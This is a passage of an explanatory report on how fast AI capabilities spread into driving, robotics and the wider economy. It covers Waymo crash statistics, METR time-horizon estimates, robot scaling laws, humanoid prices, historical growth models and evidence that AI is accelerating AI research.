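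The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of that study. Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways during the study period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Driverless cars are also often empty, so fewer people can get hurt. This affects Waymo's injury figures more than the institute's, which count crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

We can look for a trend by comparing Waymo's totals at different dates. EVMagz relayed the figures for June 2025, Waymo gave an update at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) covered the period to March 2026.

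| Driverless miles so far | Serious-injury crashes, compared with human drivers | Crashes in which an airbag deployed | Crashes with any reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 million | 91% fewer | 79% fewer | – |
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The airbag and injury figures have hardly changed since 170 million miles. Each row includes all earlier miles, which hides some recent change, but a large change would still show. If the cars had halved their rate of airbag crashes after 170 million miles, the last row would show about 86% fewer such crashes instead of 82%. The serious-injury column has improved steadily, but its latest figure represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so one crash more or fewer would change it noticeably.

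Waymo's software may still be improving even though its crash figures are flat. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, including those in which another driver hits a Waymo car stopped at a red light. Of about 79 airbag crashes, 34 were front-to-rear collisions, only 41% fewer than human drivers would have had. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 12 airbag crashes, where human drivers would have had 241. Other people's mistakes therefore limit how far the crash rate can fall. Waymo also kept adding cities, so its newer miles may have been harder to drive.

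In California, Waymo's collision rate fell from about 10 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 in the third, the lowest in seven quarters of data. These figures count any contact, however slight. But staff still helped a car remotely about once every 200 miles, the same rate as before. If that rate holds, Waymo will need more helpers as its cars drive more miles, although one helper can serve many cars.

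### Driving compared with software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (July 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure driving and software on one scale. It estimates time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD).

METR could not give a car a list of tasks of different lengths, so it used disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over. It treated an hour of driving without one as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at random at a constant rate, the length of drive that the car completes half the time is:

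time horizon = ln(2) × average time between disengagements

For example, a car that goes 100 miles between disengagements at 30 miles an hour drives for 200 minutes, so its horizon is about 139 minutes.

| Field | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics and science questions | 2 to 6 months | 4- to 64-fold |
| Tesla's FSD | about 20 months | 1.5-fold |

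The horizon for self-driving was also growing exponentially, but much more slowly. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It also found that AI agents operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but that those shorter horizons were doubling about as quickly.

The driving data are weak, though. They come from Tesla owners' survey responses and tracking apps, and these owners may switch the system on only where they know it works. The data also leave out Waymo, which does not publish the necessary figures but which METR thinks is probably far ahead of Tesla.

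Driving was also the only field in the comparison measured in real use rather than on a benchmark. Progress could have been slower because a car is a physical machine, or because AI in every field improves more slowly in real use than on tests. METR says it does not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks stays constant or grows. If it grows, the slow pace seen in driving may apply to AI in offices as much as to AI in machines.

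### Why the last failures cost the most

A time horizon describes tasks that an AI completes half the time, a success rate far too low for a car. The average passenger trip in a Californian Waymo is 4.25 miles. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one in every 62,000 trips of that length. Waymo's rate is about one in every 350,000.

Suppose a car had a time horizon of 27 hours, the figure METR reported for software in November 2026. At 30 miles an hour, it would fail about every 1,200 miles. If every failure injured someone, the car would have to become more than 200 times as reliable to match human drivers. That is almost eight doublings, which would take 13 years at Tesla's pace and a little over two at software's recent pace. Most failures are harmless, so the real gap is smaller, but a car that impresses in a demonstration can still need years of reliability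 improvements before a company can remove the driver.

Each doubling is also harder than the last, because engineers learn from failures and a better car has fewer of them. After a tenfold improvement, a fleet must drive ten times as far to produce the same number of failures. The remaining failures also tend to have less in common, so each fix prevents fewer of them. Teaching a car to handle a mattress falling off a lorry may prevent only one error, compared with thousands for a fix to badly timed lane changes.

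Proving an improvement also takes more driving as the cars get safer. By a standard statistical rule, if a car drives n miles without a certain kind of crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per mile. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, so showing that a car does better takes at least 14 million miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and could do that in under a month. But Waymo's cars now have about one such crash per 90 million miles. To show from crashes alone that a new version is safer than that, the fleet would have to drive another 270 million miles without one, about as far as it has driven in its history.

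Companies shorten the process by testing software in simulation and studying near misses. Simulation helps only as far as the simulated traffic resembles real traffic, and near misses help only as far as they predict crashes. Developers of other software rarely wait as long, since they can rerun a failed program thousands of times in an afternoon.

Robots on a production line face a milder version of the problem. Even a robot that picks up 99% of objects correctly makes 50 mistakes in a shift of 5,000 objects, and somebody has to deal with them.

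### Scaling laws for robot learning

Language models improved predictably as developers trained them with more data and computation, so robotics researchers have looked for similar scaling laws. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) compared many published studies that varied data, model size or computation. A power law generally fit the results better than a straight line. For model size, it typically explained 86% of the variation, compared with 64% for the line. According to the study, diminishing returns also make very high performance hard to reach.

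*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) asked what kind of data helps. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task many times and the robot learns to copy the movements. The researchers varied the number of objects and places that appeared in the demonstrations, then tested the robot with new ones. They fitted:

error = β × (number of training objects or places)^α

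Here β is a constant and α is a negative number. The formula roughly fit the results whether the researchers varied objects, places or both. When the objects and places stayed the same, extra demonstrations helped a lot at first and then hardly at all. A few demonstrations in each of many kitchens are therefore much more useful than a thousand in one kitchen.

This is encouraging for general-purpose robots, because it suggests that they get better in unfamiliar settings for a predictable reason. But the researchers had only six data points for each curve, too few to estimate the error floor found in language models' scaling laws, so they left it out. Their curves therefore can't show whether errors would keep falling towards zero or level off at 5%, which is a crucial difference for a commercial robot.

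Even without a floor on the error rate, a robot could need many more training places to become reliable. If α were −0.5, halving its errors would take four times as many places, and cutting them from 20% to 0.2% would take 10,000 times as many.

These laws also concern breadth, meaning the variety of situations a robot can handle, rather than precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that most research on scaling in robotics focuses on breadth. It argues that a robot can generalise very well while the manipulation data it learned from still limits its physical skill. For example, a robot might recognise every kind of plug and socket but still miss the socket by a millimetre.

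### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own reasons and that companies could collect cheaply. Nobody was recording the joint angles and grip forces of robot arms at that scale, so a company that wants such data usually has to buy robots and pay people to operate them in real time, one attempt at a time. Data from one robot may also be of limited use for another with different hands or arms.

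Simulation is one of two cheaper sources researchers use to fill the gap. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. Simulation works better for walking than for handling cloth, food or cables, because friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately.

The other source is the internet. Videos show how people open jars and fold shirts, but not how hard they press or what a robot's motors would have to do. Google's RT-2 learned from both web data and recorded robot movements. *The Curse of Precision* explains that this let it apply what it knew from the web to physical tasks and follow new, abstract instructions. Web data seems to help a robot more with understanding what someone wants than with controlling its hands.

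Robots already at work could become a third source of data. Waymo's cars record millions of miles a week while they earn fares. If a robot maker could do the same, more robots would produce more data, which would make the robots better and increase sales. This would resemble the learning by doing that Wright described, except that performance would improve instead of cost falling. But the imitation-learning results suggest that a thousand robots moving the same boxes in the same warehouse would soon add little useful data, so the robots would have to go to many different places, including ones where they do not yet work well.

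### Are humanoids getting cheaper?

The Chinese company Unitree sold its humanoid robots for an average of about $85,000 in 2023 and about $25,000 in 2025, according to company disclosures reported by Robotics and Automation News. The average price fell 46% a year, about as fast as hard disk prices and far faster than industrial robot prices.

Part of the fall probably comes from a change in which robots Unitree sells. It has introduced smaller and simpler models, and the cheapest humanoids now cost about $16,000 or less. Suppose Unitree sold only $85,000 robots in 2023 and never cut their price. If 87% of the robots it sold in 2025 were new $16,000 models, the average price would still have dropped to about $25,000.

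Robotics and Automation News estimates that prices for comparable humanoids have fallen 40% to 60% industry-wide over a few years. If comparable Unitree robots also became that much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, this would account for roughly two-fifths to three-quarters of the fall in Unitree's prices on a logarithmic scale, and the change in models would account for the rest. The industry estimate is rough because it compares a typical older price with a wide range of current ones. Some of the decline may also come from thinner margins, as it did for collaborative robots in China.

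Still, an ordinary learning curve could produce a fall this steep. If costs drop 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a 71% decline takes about 5.5 doublings, or a 45-fold increase in output. That is unrealistic for cars but not for a product that hardly existed. A company that had made 100 robots would need to reach a total of about 4,500. A second 71% decline would take a total of about 200,000, and a third about 9 million, roughly twice the number of industrial robots now at work. Humanoid prices will therefore probably fall more slowly once factories make them in large numbers.

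Price may not be holding buyers back. If a $25,000 robot worked 2,000 hours a year for three years, it would cost about $4 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision. Even at a quarter of a person's speed, it would cost about $17 to do what a person does in an hour. If such robots could do ordinary warehouse jobs reliably, companies in rich countries would have a strong reason to buy them now. Yet Robotics and Automation News reports that demand is still largely confined to pilot projects.

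The low average also doesn't describe the robots that companies such as Boston Dynamics, Figure AI and Apptronik build for industry. Those often cost more than $150,000, or $25 an hour on the same assumptions. Tesla and the robot maker 1X are aiming for $20,000 to $30,000, but Tesla's target depends on large-scale production.

### Will robots inherit the speed of software?

Optimists about robotics expect a sudden change once a single AI model can control a robot in unfamiliar places. A humanoid that understood instructions and used ordinary doors, shelves and tools could avoid much of the installation work that makes factory robots expensive. A software update could also improve every robot already sold.

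Sceptics reply that a software update cannot build more robots, strengthen a weak hand or prove that a machine is safe around children. They also expect that removing the last few failures will take longer than the first demonstrations suggest, as it did with self-driving cars.

The growth rates so far lie between those of software and those of factory robots:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
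| METR's software time horizons, November 2026 estimate | 10-fold |
| Waymo rides, 2025 | more than 3-fold |
| Waymo rides in California, year to September 2026 | 1.5-fold |
| Time between disengagements for Tesla's FSD, up to 2025 | 1.5-fold |
| Factory robots installed worldwide, 2025 | 1.1-fold |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favours the sceptics on timing. AI already drives more safely than people on most measures, yet Waymo, though well funded, still adds only a few cities at a time and pays staff to help its cars. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, while its revenue grew by only 8%. These figures include other businesses, but they do not look like those of a product that spreads at almost no cost per user.

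But the sceptics' comparison with factory robots looks too pessimistic. Waymo took many years to reach its first six metropolitan areas, then about eight months to expand to 15 cities. Some of what its software learned in San Francisco must have been useful in Nashville. The optimists expect this kind of transfer, although Waymo's is limited to a single task and very similar machines.

Humanoids could spread faster than driverless cars if their first jobs tolerate mistakes. A robot that drops a shirt can pick it up, whereas a car that misjudges a junction may kill someone. A robot maker could therefore start selling humanoids at 99% reliability and use what it learns from customers to reach 99.9%. This advantage would be smaller in homes, where a heavy robot that falls while folding laundry can still hurt someone.

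## Could AI move the economy into a new growth regime?

Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and neither electricity nor computers started a new growth regime. The argument that AI could start one rests partly on the very long history of world output and partly on the possibility that AI will do the research that improves AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

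*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. Hanson fitted three exponential growth modes to estimates of world output at 54 dates, using a formula that lets one mode replace another suddenly or gradually.

| Mode | When it became dominant | Time for output to double |
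|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's fit has the transition from farming to industry only half complete by 2020. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the second transition was much slower. Hanson uses this slow transition to explain why world output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, instead of every six.

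Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth growth mode brought a similar jump, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson calls such numbers fantastic, but notes that an accurate forecast of either earlier transition would have sounded fantastic too. In the abstract of another version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

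A new growth mode could be hard to notice at first. Hanson observes that industries growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as they run into its limits. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth is then about 4%, which looks like an ordinary good year. If the sector kept doubling, it would be half the economy within seven years, and total growth would be above 50%. Spending on AI chips and data centres is almost 1% of world output and rising fast, which resembles the start of this example but also the early growth of many industries that later slowed down.

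### Or has growth been speeding up all along?

Another interpretation of the same history is that output follows a hyperbola, with the growth rate rising as output rises. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to output and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25. The doubling time keeps halving, so output becomes infinite after 200 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like this to world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth has been slowing for decades.

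In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer suggested that growth might accelerate because more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. David Roodman, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, later applied a similar model to world output and added random shocks. In the median run, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not take this literally, but saw it as a sign that the feedback is unstable, so growth could change dramatically again.

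Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, a blog post, treats as undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest, but leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or a new mode. If Hanson is right, growth is usually steady and jumps are rare, whereas if Kremer and Roodman are right, growth usually accelerates and the past century is the exception that needs explaining. The standard explanation is that richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people who could have ideas.

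AI could restore that link, because a richer economy can build more computers. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a second feedback loop, in which machines that can replace workers produce more output, which pays for more machines. Economic models that include such machines typically predict explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30% a year.

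### How much can two million years of data tell us?

Hanson's figures for world output in the Stone Age come from two population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and about 500,000 in 750,000 BC. Those numbers imply a doubling time of 222,000 years, almost exactly the value he fitted. If the first population had been 50,000 instead, the doubling time would be 376,000 years. The data therefore show that growth was extremely slow, but they don't give a precise rate.

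The history also contains only two transitions between human economies, too few to tell how large a typical jump is. The predicted size of the next jump depends heavily on the formula. When Hanson used a simple sum of exponentials, he needed four of them, and the predicted next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years.

Hanson also compared his curves with a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his curves. Their closer fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The best-fitting hyperbola also reached infinity in 2004.

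Forecasting is a harder test. Using only data up to 1900, the simple sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred version, shown in the table, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its fitted values also imply that world growth should have passed 5% a year by 2020 and kept rising, but growth has been closer to 3%.

Steady growth is a problem for the hyperbola too, since output has grown enormously since 1900 without the growth rate rising to match. Coefficient Giving's report argues that we should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether AI would be the cause, so we need to look at how research works.

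### When research feeds on itself

Economists often describe technological progress with this equation:

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is how fast technology improves. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) determines how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage gain each year, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find.

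Suppose λ is 0.8, φ is 0.4, and the number of human researchers grows by 2% a year. Growth in technology then settles at:

λ × 2% / (1 − φ) = 0.8 × 2% / 0.6 ≈ 2.7% a year

It stays at 2.7% however advanced the technology becomes. The number of researchers sets the pace, and human populations grow slowly.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and A is the efficiency of their algorithms. When the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and with suitable units the equation becomes:

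dA/dt = A^(φ + λ)

As A rises, its percentage growth rate rises if φ + λ is above 1 and falls if the sum is below 1. In every row of the table, the first doubling of A takes a year and λ is 0.8.

| φ | φ + λ | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 12 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 12 months | 3.5 months | 5.8 years |

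In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after 7.7 years, which cannot happen under exponential growth. The exponents are the same ones that gave steady growth of 2.7% with human researchers, and only the source of the researchers is different.

Existing estimates don't settle which row is closest to the truth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's measure of the returns to research corresponds to λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Their estimate is close to the first row for Stockfish and to the last row for computer vision, but the interval for computer vision includes both outcomes.

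*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the American think tank FAI, criticises models of this general kind because their long-run results depend on a small difference in one exponent. If the exponent is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually dominate, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. This is a good reason to ignore the prediction of infinite output, but the criticism matters less over a decade or two. With exponents of 0.98 and 1.02, the ten doublings take 10.7 and 9.4 years. Even in the first row of the table, algorithms become a thousand times as efficient in 20 years.

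Growth can't actually reach infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite natural systems usually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before that point. They add that nobody knows when those frictions would become strong in AI research.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best direct evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were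 nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

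Anthropic's unreleased models also helped to raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They make it much harder to believe that one model jumped ahead and progress then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who sees only the public models could still argue this.

A speed-up can have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the current speed-up, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

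Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so reading the full version might not settle the question either.

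Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on work that needs judgement may not have doubled.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not work on the assessment, makes a rough calculation:

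1. Capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms. If computation kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computation for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so they must be getting through four to nine times as much.
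3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This brings the estimate to about tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally report a 12-fold gain, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But Cotra made a choice at each step, and different choices could give a much larger or smaller number. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The forecasts that followed

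Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean an AI that a company would rather have on its own, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

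METR's assessment was their largest single reason. They calculate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. The gap could mean that the model's forecast was too low or that the measurement is too high. The group mostly concluded that the forecast was too low, though it published quickly and warned that its calculations might contain errors.

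Most of its simpler methods predict a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them extrapolate from Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, for example, more than one of these forecasts will be too early.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Coefficient Giving report on explosive growth, drew a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now finds it considerably more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, but he is still unsure whether progress will then keep accelerating without any more chips. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

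### What could hold back AI research?

Researchers can think faster than their experiments can run, so some economists expect extra research labour to be almost useless unless computation grows equally fast. Davidson argues that METR's result rules out this strong version of the bottleneck argument, because the pace of progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in computation. A bottleneck could still appear later.

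A simple example shows why. Suppose that before AI, researchers' own work took 70% of the time in a typical project, and experiments that nobody could hurry took the other 30%. Making the researchers 12 times as fast would make the project:

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/12) ≈ 2.8 times as fast

This matches both the employees' reports and Cotra's estimate for algorithms. But even infinitely fast researchers would make the project only 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3), so Anthropic would already have most of the gain it could ever get. Cotra's calculation fits the same figures, but in it the pace can keep rising as researchers speed up.

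The need for computation to run experiments could also change the research equation's result. If researchers and computation matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, λ, the exponent on L, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With φ at 0.4, φ + λ drops from 1.2 to 0.8, and the explosion disappears. The true effect is probably smaller, since better algorithms let some experiments run with less computation. But Davidson warns that some improvements may work only in larger models, which would make chips matter more.

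METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR may well be right, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and a growth regime lasts much longer than a year.

### Faster research and faster economic growth

AI could improve very quickly while the economy grows only a little faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates what AI can do from whether people use it and whether it transforms society. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of jobs only by 2116. Both dates may now look late, but the 69-year gap shows how differently the same experts treated the two questions. Narayanan and Kapoor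 expect a gap for similar reasons.

Anthropic's own economists published scenarios in September 2026 that translate AI progress into growth. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces some workers to look for new occupations. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports the results for the United States:

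| Scenario | Share of all tasks that use AI by 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | nearly 12% |

The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the substantial scenario, growth is about twice its normal rate. The median American adult surveyed by Korinek and colleagues gave answers consistent with the substantial scenario. Neither scenario would look anything like the earlier transitions Hanson describes.

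In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, which would double the economy in about five years if it lasted. This would be a new growth regime, though the doubling time would be more than 100 times as long as the one Hanson extrapolated. The scenario ends in 2030, so it doesn't show whether growth would stay that high. Workers as a group would earn no more than without AI, because their share of income would fall from 60% to 45%.

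Even very capable AI adds less to output if other work stays slow. Suppose AI did a third of all work at no cost, and the people it replaced moved into the remaining two-thirds. If the economy still needed every kind of work in the same proportions, output could rise by half and no further, even if the AI became a thousand times faster. If AI did 90% of the work, output could rise tenfold. Growth therefore continues only as long as AI keeps taking over new kinds of work, or people choose to buy more of what AI makes cheap.

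Much of the remaining work is physical. Anthropic's scenarios leave out robots that could automate manual jobs, so they may underestimate growth if robotics advances quickly. So far robots are spreading at an ordinary pace, with the world's stock of factory robots growing by 9% in 2025. The scenarios also leave out recessions and political opposition to AI, which could slow growth.

If robots could do all physical work, growth would depend on how quickly the machines could build a copy of themselves and of the mines, chip factories and power stations they need. A system that could do this in a year would double output every year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. To double output every two weeks, it would have to build all of that in two weeks, while a large data centre alone now takes about two years.
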